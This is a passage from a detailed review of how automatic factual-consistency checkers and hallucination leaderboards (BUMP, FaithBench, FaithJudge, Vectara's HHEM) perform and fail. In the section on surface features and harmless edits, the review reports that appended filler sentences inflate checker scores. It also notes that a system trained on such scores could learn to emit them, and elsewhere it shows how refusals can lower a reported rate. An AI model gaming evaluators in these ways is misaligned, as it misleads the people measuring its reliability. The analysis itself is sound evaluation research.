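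Some results on individual datasets are more extreme than the averages. On SummEval, FactCC has an AUC of 75.9 but an accuracy of 18.4%, the same as a filter that flags every summary, since 18.4% of the summaries are inconsistent. In the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues, 89.8% are inconsistent, so flagging everything gives an accuracy of 89.8%, which is exactly what BARTScore and QuestEval both get. Cohen's kappa is a better guide because it corrects for this imbalance. With thresholds from other datasets, it averaged 0.41 for both Q² and the NLI model and 0.09 for BARTScore, so Q²'s one-point lead in accuracy is not a clear win.

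Opitz attributes the changes in ranking to differences in how metrics spread their scores. The metrics that dropped had more variable scores on average, although BARTScore also dropped and had the least variable scores of all. Wu and colleagues likewise found that metrics with similar performance can have very different scores. On XSum summaries, an NLI model gave many scores near 0 and many near 1, while SummaC and QAFactEval gave confident scores only at the low end.

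AggreFact, a benchmark of news summaries that later became part of LLM-AggreFact, provides more direct evidence. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) built it from nine labelled datasets. For every metric that needs a threshold, the best threshold was higher on average for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum. XSum summaries copy less wording from the source article, so even consistent ones get lower scores, and a single threshold will work poorly for at least one of the two collections.

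The best threshold also depends on what it is used for. Godbole and Jia used a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck to estimate how often six systems produced unsupported claims, choosing the threshold on one system and applying it to the other five. For answers to search questions, the estimated error rates were off by an average of 14.4 percentage points at the default threshold of 0.5. Tuning the threshold to match the first system's error rate reduced the average gap to 3.4 points, but tuning it for balanced accuracy increased the gap to 20.2.

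A checker that filters claims well can still give a poor estimate of how many are unsupported. Suppose 5% of claims are unsupported, and a checker flags 80% of those and 20% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, but it flags 23% of all claims (4% + 19%), more than four times the true rate.

### Summaries from newer systems

Many of the labelled summaries in *TRUE* come from systems that were already out of date in 2022. Tang and colleagues suspected that metrics had improved mainly at detecting the errors of such systems. They divided the summaries in AggreFact into three groups: those from systems that predate the Transformer (the design behind current language models), those from early Transformers such as GPT-2, and those from the best fine-tuned models of the time, BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table gives balanced accuracy for the first and last groups, with thresholds chosen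 separately for each dataset and group.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, oldest | CNN/DailyMail, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |

On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval was the best of these five metrics on the oldest systems and the worst on the newest. The five trained metrics in the study lost about 10 points on average, and four ways of prompting ChatGPT lost about 16. Old systems produced 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so an overall average mostly reflects how well a metric handles them. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the kind of errors, since old systems made obvious ones, such as repetition, that are easier to detect than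 the subtler errors of newer systems.

XSum shows no such drop, and several metrics did slightly better on the newest systems. This may be because metrics already performed poorly on XSum's abstractive summaries, whichever system wrote them. The age groups also draw on different labelled datasets, whose annotators followed different instructions. Annotators for two datasets labelled summaries by the same model, BART, and found different mixtures of errors. Some of the apparent effect of age could therefore come from the labels.

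The choice of threshold also affects these scores. When Tang and colleagues used one threshold for all the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, QuestEval's score rose from 63.7 to 70.2, while SummaC-Conv's fell from 70.3 to 61.0. With margins of error of three to four points, no trained metric was significantly better than QuestEval, and QuestEval was not significantly better than every one of them. The study provides weaker evidence for choosing a particular metric now than for the drop in metrics' accuracy between the oldest systems' summaries and the newest.

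The newest systems in AggreFact are old by current standards, and Tang and colleagues recommended adding summaries by large language models. The later LLM-AggreFact includes output from these models, but its AggreFact portion still consists of summaries by fine-tuned models.

### Three tasks without a GPU

In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) also compared detectors across tasks, using only ones that run on a laptop. They took 3,000 examples each of question answering, dialogue and summarisation from HaluEval, and for each task used 1,000 to set thresholds and 2,000 for testing. The semantic similarity score compares one vector for the whole output with one for the source. The combined score is a weighted average of this score and the NLI model's probability that the output is not entailed. The table gives AUC.

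| Detector | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 81.7 | 61.2 | 56.3 |
| Semantic similarity | 73.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 |
| BERTScore | 82.1 | 63.7 | 46.9 |
| NLI model (184 million parameters) | 79.5 | 71.3 | 56.7 |
| Similarity and NLI combined | 87.3 | 74.9 | 57.4 |

No detector does well on all three tasks. The combined score ranks first on each, but on summaries its lead over the NLI model is within the margin of error. Neither is much better than chance there. BERTScore has the highest F1 on summaries (0.658) only because it flags nearly all of them, including 99.1% of the hallucinated ones.

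The good results on question answering also call for caution, because Faujdar and Kadvani treat overlap with the source as a sign of hallucination, whereas *TRUE* treats it as a sign of consistency. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers to sound plausible, and they tend to share more words with the source than the correct ones do. Some correct answers are only a word or two long, such as "two", so the overlap scores may partly measure length. The combined score gives 60% of its weight to similarity on this task. The same rule would probably penalise supported replies in the early BEGIN data, because they resemble their sources far more closely than unsupported ones do.

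The NLI model failed on summaries partly because it read only the first 800 characters of each article, and the median article has 3,458. Doubling the limit to 1,600 raised its AUC from 56.7 to 62.9, but at 3,200 characters the AUC fell back to 57.7, probably because many inputs then exceeded the model's configured length.

Faujdar and Kadvani then split each article into 800-character pieces and scored the summary sentence by sentence, much as SummaC does. Averaging the sentence scores gave an AUC of 68.3, and taking the minimum gave 63.3. This still ran on a laptop but took about 20 times as many NLI calls. The remaining gap between summaries and the other tasks is hard to interpret because HaluEval's "faithful" labels for summaries are unreliable.

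## Altered summaries as tests: what makes a metric's score change

Labelled summaries differ in many ways at once. An inconsistent summary may also be longer than a consistent one or copy less from the source, so a metric can rank the two correctly because of these other differences. A controlled test avoids this by changing only one thing in a summary. If a source says that Madonna was born in 1958, changing the year in a correct summary to 1985 should lower the score, but rewording "was born in Michigan" as "is a native of Michigan" should hardly affect it. *GO FIGURE* (2020) lists five conditions for a valid metric, including that its scores change with the level of inconsistency in a summary.

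### BUMP: pairs that differ by one error

*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) contains 889 pairs of summaries for 200 CNN/DailyMail articles. Mechanical Turk workers created each pair by adding one error to an article's reference summary with as small an edit as possible. For half of the articles, the researchers told workers which type of error to make, which produced 693 pairs. For the other half, a different group of workers could make any error, which produced 196 pairs.

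The types describe which part of a statement is wrong. A predicate error changes what happened, an entity error changes who or what was involved, and a circumstance error changes the time, duration or place. Each of these can be intrinsic or extrinsic, which makes six types. The seventh, a coreference error, is a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing. In one intrinsic entity error, a worker changed the value of a drugs haul from $105 million to $250 million. The article contains the number 250, but as a weight in kilograms.

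Ma and colleagues evaluate metrics in two ways. They define consistency as the share of pairs in which the edited summary scores lower than the original. ROC AUC measures how well the scores separate all the original summaries from all the edited ones. The following invented scores show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Article | Metric A, original | Metric A, edited | Metric B, original | Metric B, edited |
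|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Metric A ranks every pair correctly, but its AUC is only 10/16, or 62.5%, because many original summaries score below the edited summary of another article. No threshold classifies more than five of the eight summaries correctly. With $n$ evenly spaced pairs of this kind, the AUC is $(n+1)/(2n)$, which approaches 50% as $n$ grows. Metric B misses two of the four errors, so it ranks only half the pairs correctly. Its AUC is 75%, counting ties as half, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies six summaries correctly.

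The table shows results for nine of the twelve metrics on the 693 pairs with assigned error types. DAE checks entailment separately for each grammatical link in a summary. The first column includes coreference errors, which are neither intrinsic nor extrinsic.

| Metric | Pairs ranked correctly | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 92.3% | 93.3% | 60.1 |
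| CoCo | 90.8% | 88.7% | 92.6% | 56.4 |
| DAE | 87.9% | 87.4% | 88.9% | 63.7 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 71.5 |
| QuestEval | 78.6% | 75.8% | 80.7% | 62.0 |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 70.3% | 74.0% | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 53.2 |
| Q² | 65.7% | 64.1% | 71.0% | 64.2 |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 57.7% | 59.5% | 57.2 |

BARTScore resembles metric A. Q² is closer to metric B, probably because its score stays the same when none of its questions covers the edit, and a tie counts as a failure.

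CoCo, like BARTScore, relies on the probabilities that a summarisation model gives to a summary's words. It comes from Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, who wanted to separate what a model takes from the source from what it writes out of habit. A model that has often seen "green leaves" may write that phrase about an article on red maple leaves. CoCo therefore computes the probability of each key word $y_t$ twice, once with the full source $X$ and once with a version $X'$ in which the relevant passages are masked:

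$$\text{CoCo} = \frac{1}{|Y'|}\sum_{y_t \in Y'} \Big[\Pr(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) - \Pr(y_t \mid X', y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $Y'$ is the set of key words, such as nouns and verbs. If "red" has a probability of 0.7 with the article and 0.1 without it, it contributes 0.6 to the score. If the probabilities for "green" are 0.3 and 0.4, it contributes −0.1. Replacing a supported word usually lowers such a score, but the score also depends on how predictable the rest of the summary is. This predictability varies from article to article, which may explain the low AUC.

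The low AUCs are partly due to the reference summaries, some of which, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, were already inconsistent before editing. A metric's AUC falls when it correctly gives such a reference a low score. The ranking within a pair is still valid, because the edited version always has one more error.

Intrinsic errors were harder to rank than extrinsic ones for every metric in the table. ROUGE-2 dropped the most, by about 21 points, while the other metrics dropped by one to seven. A wrong word taken from the article barely reduces a summary's overlap with it. On AUC, however, BARTScore, DAE and FactCC separated intrinsic errors slightly better than extrinsic ones. FactCC's result is consistent with its training on names and numbers swapped within an article.

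Errors that workers chose freely were often subtler than those of an assigned type. One article described a lift shaft that several businesses shared, and the reference summary called it "communal". A worker with an assigned error type changed the shaft to a staircase, and the summary's score fell on nine of the twelve metrics. A worker with a free choice changed "communal" to "private", and the score fell on only four. Ma and colleagues picked this example to show the contrast, but DAE's overall share of correctly ranked pairs was also lower for freely chosen errors (75.5%) than for assigned ones (87.9%).

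### Metrics that follow copying, length and perplexity

A metric can respond to an error even if its score depends mainly on something else. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared learned metrics with measures that ignore meaning. On SummEval, density (the average length of copied passages) matched human consistency scores about as well as DAE did and better than FactCC.

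The first two columns below give Spearman correlations over individual summaries. The last two give the share of system pairs that each metric ranked in the same order as human raters did. The abstractive group contains systems that copy relatively little and have an average human score above 4.5 out of 5.

| Metric | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with density | All system pairs | Pairs in the abstractive group |
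|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | – | – | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | – | – | 85.3% | 59.2% |

The correlations alone don't prove that FactCC and DAE rely on copying. Human scores contain random error and density doesn't, so any metric's correlation with human scores will look low next to its correlation with density. The last column is stronger evidence, because both metrics do worse than chance once the systems copy to a similar extent. But the human scores in that comparison are all within half a point of each other, so the correct order is uncertain.

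The checker in the last row has a second component for predicting density from the model's internal representation of the text. Training adjusts the representation to make this prediction fail, so the checker is less able to use copying as a shortcut. This checker was the only metric that did better than chance in the abstractive group.

Durmus and colleagues found similar patterns in dialogue. Learned metrics of consistency with a source again correlated more strongly with copying than with human judgment, as several did on BEGIN. For the overall quality of a reply, a combination of two simple measures, length and perplexity, matched human ratings on TopicalChat better than any of three learned metrics, although neither measure depends on what the other speaker said. USL-H, the best of the three learned metrics, had a correlation of 0.32 with human ratings and 0.36 with length.

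### How far surface features go

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, built a small neural network to predict human labels from six surface features. These included the word pairs a summary shares with its source, the proportion of its names that appear in the source, and how much shorter it is than the source. They trained the network on news summaries, then used it to predict labels for other material, such as answers to search questions, clinical notes and summaries of conversations.

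Ramprasad and Wallace report that a model based on surface features performed about as well as leading metrics. They note that it had an advantage because it learned from human labels, while specialised checkers learn largely from synthetic examples. Even so, surface features must predict a good part of the human labels, so a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a metric compares meanings.

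They then used the network to sort the test examples into easy ones, which it labelled correctly with high confidence, and hard ones, which it labelled incorrectly with high confidence. Every metric, including a language-model judge based on GPT-4o-mini, had a lower AUC on the hard examples than on the easy ones. The drop was largest for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. Some of the drop probably comes from wrong labels, as with the hard cases in *TRUE*, because an example also counts as hard when the network is right and the annotator was wrong.

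### Real corrections and harmless rewording

BUMP adds errors to human-written summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace also tested the reverse, using summaries by large language models in which annotators had found an error and corrected it with a minimal edit. For comparison, they had GPT-4 rewrite the uncorrected summaries in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing, reordering sentences or using synonyms. A good metric's score should rise for the corrected summaries and stay about the same for the rewritten ones.

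Only the GPT-4o-mini judge did this reliably. QuestEval's scores barely changed when people corrected the errors. SummaC-Conv, UniEval (a T5 model that scores a summary by answering yes-or-no questions about it) and AlignScore were often too sensitive to harmless edits. MiniCheck and UniEval gave lower scores to rewordings that contained negations, such as when "the author mistakenly believed the test was on a certain day" became "the author did not realise the test was not on that day".

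Most metrics also scored an inconsistent summary higher when GPT-4 added an irrelevant sentence from the source, and the gain was often as large as the gain from a real correction. Averaging partly explains this, since an unsupported sentence lowers the mean score less in a longer summary.

Sentences with no content can have the same effect. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries and added them to the end of other summaries. MiniCheck's example below uses only the fragment "The document discusses", and the other two use "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

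| Metric | Claim | Score | Phrase alone | Claim and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on 29 November 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people, 142 of them students, are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

These are selected examples, and the average gain was 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as from a real correction. MiniCheck's 0.49 is the mean of the two separate scores, so taking the minimum would have prevented the increase. The other two scores are well above the mean, which suggests that the phrase also changed how the checker scored the claim. But one filler, a general remark about the complexity of difficult topics, lowered every metric's score.

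### The one language-model judge

The GPT-4o-mini judge gave lower scores when the researchers appended the phrases, and when they asked for its reasons, it sometimes identified the phrase as misleading. But it gave higher scores when they replaced the whole summary with a disclaimer that interpretations may differ.

The judge's main weakness was that its own knowledge affected its scores. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles and versions altered to support a false claim. For each document, the judge scored one supported claim and one unsupported claim. It scored the unsupported claim higher in 0.2% of cases with the genuine articles and 3.1% with the altered ones, where the unsupported claim was actually true. The gap between the two scores also narrowed with the altered articles, so a fixed threshold would be less reliable for fiction, recent changes or documents that contain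 mistakes.

This is the only evidence on prompted judges among the controlled tests described here, and it comes from one small model from 2024. *BUMP* and the work by Durmus and colleagues cover only older metrics, and the long-document test below includes recent checkers but no prompted judges.

### Long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used GPT-4o to make seven kinds of supposedly harmless edits to 711 summaries of science-fiction stories, European human-rights judgments and computer-science papers. The sources average about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens, too long for most of the six metrics to process at once. They therefore retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, along with their neighbours, kept the best score for each summary sentence and averaged those scores, as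 SummaC-ZS does. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck could process a full document.

The table gives mean scores for the legal summaries.

| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrased | Made more concise | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
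| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12. MiniCheck and UniEval changed much less on average, although increases and decreases can cancel out in an average. The large drops for negated summaries are not good evidence of a fault in the metrics. GPT-4o was supposed to add negations without changing the meaning, but an NLI model found that 54% to 68% of the resulting sentences contradicted the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a negation can look like a contradiction when the checker is given only one sentence. But in their own published example, the edit changed a weakness of neural networks from problematic for fluid simulations to "not problematic", which should lower a metric's score.

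The amount of source text given to a metric can affect its score as much as the summary's wording does. Adding two neighbouring sentences on each side of every retrieved legal sentence raised AlignScore's mean from 0.36 to 0.64 for the same unedited summaries, but raised SummaC-Conv's only from 0.33 to 0.34. A threshold set with one retrieval window therefore will not suit another.

For the legal judgments and the stories, claims that resembled many parts of the source got lower scores. Mujahid and colleagues take this as a sign that metrics struggle when the evidence is spread out. But they had no human labels, so the scores may have been lower because those claims contained more errors.

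### Are constructed errors a fair test?

A metric could fail these tests and still work well in practice if models don't make such errors. There is some evidence for this. Metrics had AUCs of 50 to 70 on BUMP but mostly 70 to 84 on QAGS's CNN/DailyMail summaries, which contain errors made by a model. Some metrics also ranked very differently on the two datasets. Training FactCC on artificial errors didn't make it good at detecting real ones, and testing metrics on artificial errors could be misleading in the same way.

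Ma and colleagues also show that a BART summariser gives their edited summaries a lower probability than its own output. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a summariser searches for probable text and would probably give its own output a higher probability than most human-written summaries, with or without errors.

Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people apply these metrics to any system's output, so it is unclear what would count as an unusual input. This argument is convincing for paraphrases, because different models word the same facts differently, but weaker for a sentence that declares the summary correct, which few systems would write unprompted. However, a system that is trained on a metric's scores, or that generates many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, could output such sentences more often.

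The objection doesn't apply to the corrected summaries, since language models made those errors and people fixed them. QuestEval's scores didn't respond to the corrections, which is a better reason to distrust it than any score on BUMP.

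## A published hallucination rate: Vectara's leaderboard, FaithBench and FaithJudge

Vectara, which sells software for building systems that answer questions from a customer's documents, has published hallucination rates for language models since 2023. Its leaderboard now covers well over a hundred models. Each rate is the share of a model's summaries that Vectara's own checker flags as hallucinated, so the checker's mistakes on individual summaries affect the published rate.

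### From scores to a rate

Vectara gives every model the same articles and the same prompt. The prompt asks for a concise summary that uses only the information in the passage, makes no inferences and is at most 20% of the passage's length. The checker, HHEM, then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{summaries that score below 0.5}}{\text{articles that the model summarised}}$$

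HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, is a trained checker like FactCC and MiniCheck. Vectara named it after Simon Hughes, a colleague who died in November 2023, according to Hugging Face, which hosts the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Vectara, report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the open version has 110 million parameters. Vectara keeps most details of the training confidential.

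The rate is the share of summaries with at least one error, so a summary with one wrong date counts as much as one with an invented paragraph. The rate also tends to rise with summary length. If each sentence has an independent 2% chance of containing an error, a three-sentence summary has a 5.9% chance of containing at least one and a ten-sentence summary has an 18.3% chance. A model that writes shorter summaries will therefore look more reliable, which is one reason to read the rate alongside the average summary length that Vectara also publishes.

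Refusals can also lower the rate, because they aren't counted in the denominator. Suppose a model summarises 100 articles and hallucinates in 10 of the 20 hardest and 4 of the other 80, for a rate of 14%. If it refused the 20 hardest, its rate would be 4 in 80, or 5%. Vectara therefore reports an answer rate, the share of articles that a model summarised, and its chart of the 25 best models included only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

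Even with that limit, refusals can lower a model's rate. If a model would hallucinate on 10 articles in 100 but refuses five of those ten, its rate is 5.3% (5 of 95) instead of 10%. Refusals will rarely help that much, because all five would have to be on articles the model would otherwise get wrong.

### Two sets of articles

By 2025 the best models had bunched together at the top of the original leaderboard, so Vectara replaced the articles.

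| | Original set | Later set |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000 | 7,731 |
| Length | Median of about 217 words | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Material | News, Wikipedia and passages from older research datasets | Ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and technology |
| Checker | HHEM-1.0, later HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 |

A quarter of the original passages had 42 words or fewer. Vectara classes about half of the new articles as highly complex. One of these is an extract from a technical manual on how a chip's pin voltages determine the way it starts up.

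Vectara published the first results on the new set in late 2025, just after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These rankings are from the launch and may have changed, since the leaderboard's code repository was still changing in May 2026.

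The new rates were much higher than the old ones. Vectara expected this because the new articles are harder. It found that models hallucinated more on complex articles and generally on longer ones, but longer articles also allow longer summaries, which have more room for errors. The prompt also changed slightly, and so did the checker. The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used HHEM-2.1, while DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard* page lists the commercial HHEM-2.3 for the new set. A rise in one model's rate between the two sets therefore doesn't show that the model got worse, or how much of the difference comes from the articles.

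The larger set reduces chance variation. For a model with a hallucination rate of 2%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 articles and 0.3 with 7,731. Vectara presents the larger set as more reliable, which is true with respect to sampling error, but adding articles does not correct mistakes that the checker makes consistently.

### How checker errors change the rate

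Let $p$ be the true share of hallucinated summaries, $s$ the share of those that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of consistent summaries that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is

$$r = sp + f(1-p)$$

A checker that catches 90% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 5% of consistent ones would be excellent by the standards of the tests described so far.

| True rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
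|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| 4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 8.4% |

The middle columns are shares of all summaries. At a true rate of 2%, nearly three quarters of the flagged summaries are consistent. The model with a true rate of 4% hallucinates twice as often as the one with 2%, but its reported rate is only a quarter higher.

The checker probably makes different errors on different models, because several checkers give higher scores to copied wording. The ranking would still be right if the errors were the same for every model, but different errors can change it. Suppose the checker catches 90% of hallucinated summaries. One model has a true hallucination rate of 4% and copies heavily, so the checker wrongly flags only 2% of its consistent summaries and reports a rate of 5.5%. A second model hallucinates half as often but paraphrases, so the checker wrongly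 flags 6% of its consistent summaries and reports a rate of 7.7%. The better model therefore ranks lower.

Anyone who knew both error rates could solve for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Vectara's announcement doesn't include the share of hallucinations its new checker catches or its false-alarm rate. The reported hallucination rate can't be lower than the false-alarm rate unless the checker flags consistent summaries more often than hallucinated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's reported rate is 3.3%, so HHEM's false-alarm rate on its summaries is probably at most 3.3%. That is low, but a checker can achieve it by flagging very little. If HHEM caught half of the hallucinations and raised false alarms on 2% of consistent summaries, a reported 3.3% would mean a true rate of 2.7%. If it caught 30% and raised false alarms on 1%, the true rate would be 7.9%.

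Outsiders can't easily find out which is closer, because the articles are private, which stops developers from training on them, and the current checker is a commercial product. Vectara built HHEM, runs the leaderboard with it, and ended its announcement by advertising HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations. High rates for famous models help sell both. This conflict of interest is a reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence that the numbers are wrong, and Vectara's researchers have published some of the least flattering results for HHEM.

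### FaithBench: summaries that detectors disagree about

Those results come from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of human-labelled summaries by ten language models from eight families. The researchers took the summaries from Vectara's original leaderboard. They mostly chose the smallest current model in each family, reasoning that people use these more than the large ones.

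To avoid spending annotators' time on obvious cases, FaithBench used five detectors: two entailment-based checkers from Google, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. It kept articles for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After it removed noisy passages and sports reports that needed specialist knowledge, 75 articles and 750 summaries remained.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages in the summaries. Two or three worked on each summary, with a tool that highlighted source sentences of similar meaning. They used three labels:

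- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.
- Benign: the source doesn't support it, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that is not benign, because it contradicts the source or adds something that is neither supported nor true.

The year 2016 in the summaries about Zac Goldsmith would be benign, because it is correct but missing from the article. Contradictions are harder to classify. Bao and colleagues imagine a passage that says water has a smell and a summary that calls it odourless. The summary is correct but contradicts its source, so it could count as benign or unwanted, depending on whether a reader would find the correction acceptable.

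Annotators worked alone at first, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their differences but did not have to resolve them. After the discussion, alpha was 0.749 for the choice between consistent and unwanted. It was 0.679 with benign as a third category, and 0.582 when questionable was the third category and benign counted as consistent. As with SummEval, agreement before the discussion is more informative, because even specialists missed errors or disagreed about what counted as one.

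The labels also change the models' ranking. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that any annotator had applied to any part of it.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 66.7% | 77.3% |
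| Mistral 7B | 69.3% | 77.3% | 84.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place among the ten models if only unwanted hallucinations count, but drops to seventh if benign ones count too. It often added true background information that wasn't in the article. With 75 summaries per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points, so many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

### Why the detectors scored near 50%

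The next table shows balanced accuracy on FaithBench for some of the detectors that Bao and colleagues tested. The researchers counted summaries labeled unwanted or questionable as hallucinated and the rest as consistent.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAGAS, which checks claims separately, with GPT-4o | 62.3% |
| o1-mini, simple prompt | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 56.2% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.3% |
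| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 50.1% |
| HHEM-1 | 48.7% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that the detectors are hardly better than guessing on ordinary summaries, because the selection of hard cases lowers these scores by itself. Imagine five detectors that each classify 80% of summaries correctly, with independent errors. They will split three to two on about a quarter of summaries. In those splits the majority is right 80% of the time, and each detector is in the majority 60% of the time, so its accuracy there is

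$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

The same detectors score 80% on all the summaries and 56% on those to which they give conflicting labels. Selecting summaries this way lowers scores most for the detectors used in the selection, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o. But AlignScore and MiniCheck were not used in the selection and did no better, which means many of these summaries must be hard for other reasons.

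Tamber and colleagues also ran HHEM-2.1-Open on three other collections. Its balanced accuracy was 76.6% on AggreFact summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5, 69.4% on TofuEval's meeting summaries and 64.4% on the summaries in RAGTruth, a collection of language-model responses with labelled hallucinations. The RAGTruth figure is low for a checker whose training data included other parts of that collection. GPT-4o scored higher on all three with either of two prompts for judging whole summaries. These results are a fairer guide to HHEM than FaithBench is, but they are for an open version older than the one used for the current leaderboard.

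FaithBench is more useful for showing what kind of mistake detectors make. For nine of the 13 detectors in the error analysis by Bao and colleagues, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had accepted as consistent. A leaderboard that uses such a detector is therefore likely to miss hallucinations in difficult summaries, which would make the reported rate too low. False alarms raise the rate, and the net effect depends on how many summaries are difficult.

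Splitting a summary into claims could catch more of these errors, but it doesn't help on every benchmark. When Tamber and colleagues used HHEM-2.1-Open to check each claim separately, its balanced accuracy rose from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench but fell from 69.4% to 60.9% on TofuEval.

### FaithJudge: showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, uses FaithBench's annotations as examples for a language-model judge. When the judge scores a new summary of an article, its prompt includes the other summaries of that article, with each hallucinated passage marked and labeled, and usually the part of the source that the passage conflicts with.

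Suppose the source says Madonna was born in 1958. In an earlier summary, annotators marked "1985" as unwanted and linked it to the correct year. If a new summary places her birth "in the mid-eighties", it makes the same mistake in different words. The annotated example points the judge to that date, which it would otherwise have to identify as a problem without help.

To test the method, Tamber and colleagues had the judge score each of the ten summaries of an article using the annotations for the other nine. They used the annotators' majority label and left out questionable and benign cases. The table gives balanced accuracy for the same models with FaithJudge and with the better of two ordinary prompts for judging whole summaries.

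| Judge | Best ordinary prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68.8% | 84.0% |

With o3-mini, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81%) and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). This test left out summaries with disputed labels, which made the task easier. On the 72 FaithBench articles used for a new leaderboard, where questionable and benign summaries counted as hallucinated, FaithJudge scored 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for an ordinary prompt. That is still a large gain, about 12 points. The gain on RAGTruth's three tasks (summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data) was between 4 and 10 points.

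More examples helped the judge find more hallucinations but also caused slightly more false alarms. Some of the gain may come from learning the annotators' habits. Nine labelled summaries show how strictly the annotators treated a particular article, and a judge that copies their strictness will agree with them more often, even where other careful readers would not. This is useful for extending a set of annotations, but it means that agreement with the same annotators can overstate the judge's accuracy.

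The method also works only for articles that people have already annotated. To cover Vectara's new set with ten labelled summaries per article, annotators would have to mark more than 77,000 summaries. The examples come from 2024 models, so they would help the judge less with a newer model that makes different mistakes. Tamber and colleagues tested the method only on summaries from the same ten models that produced the examples.

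### One model, several rates

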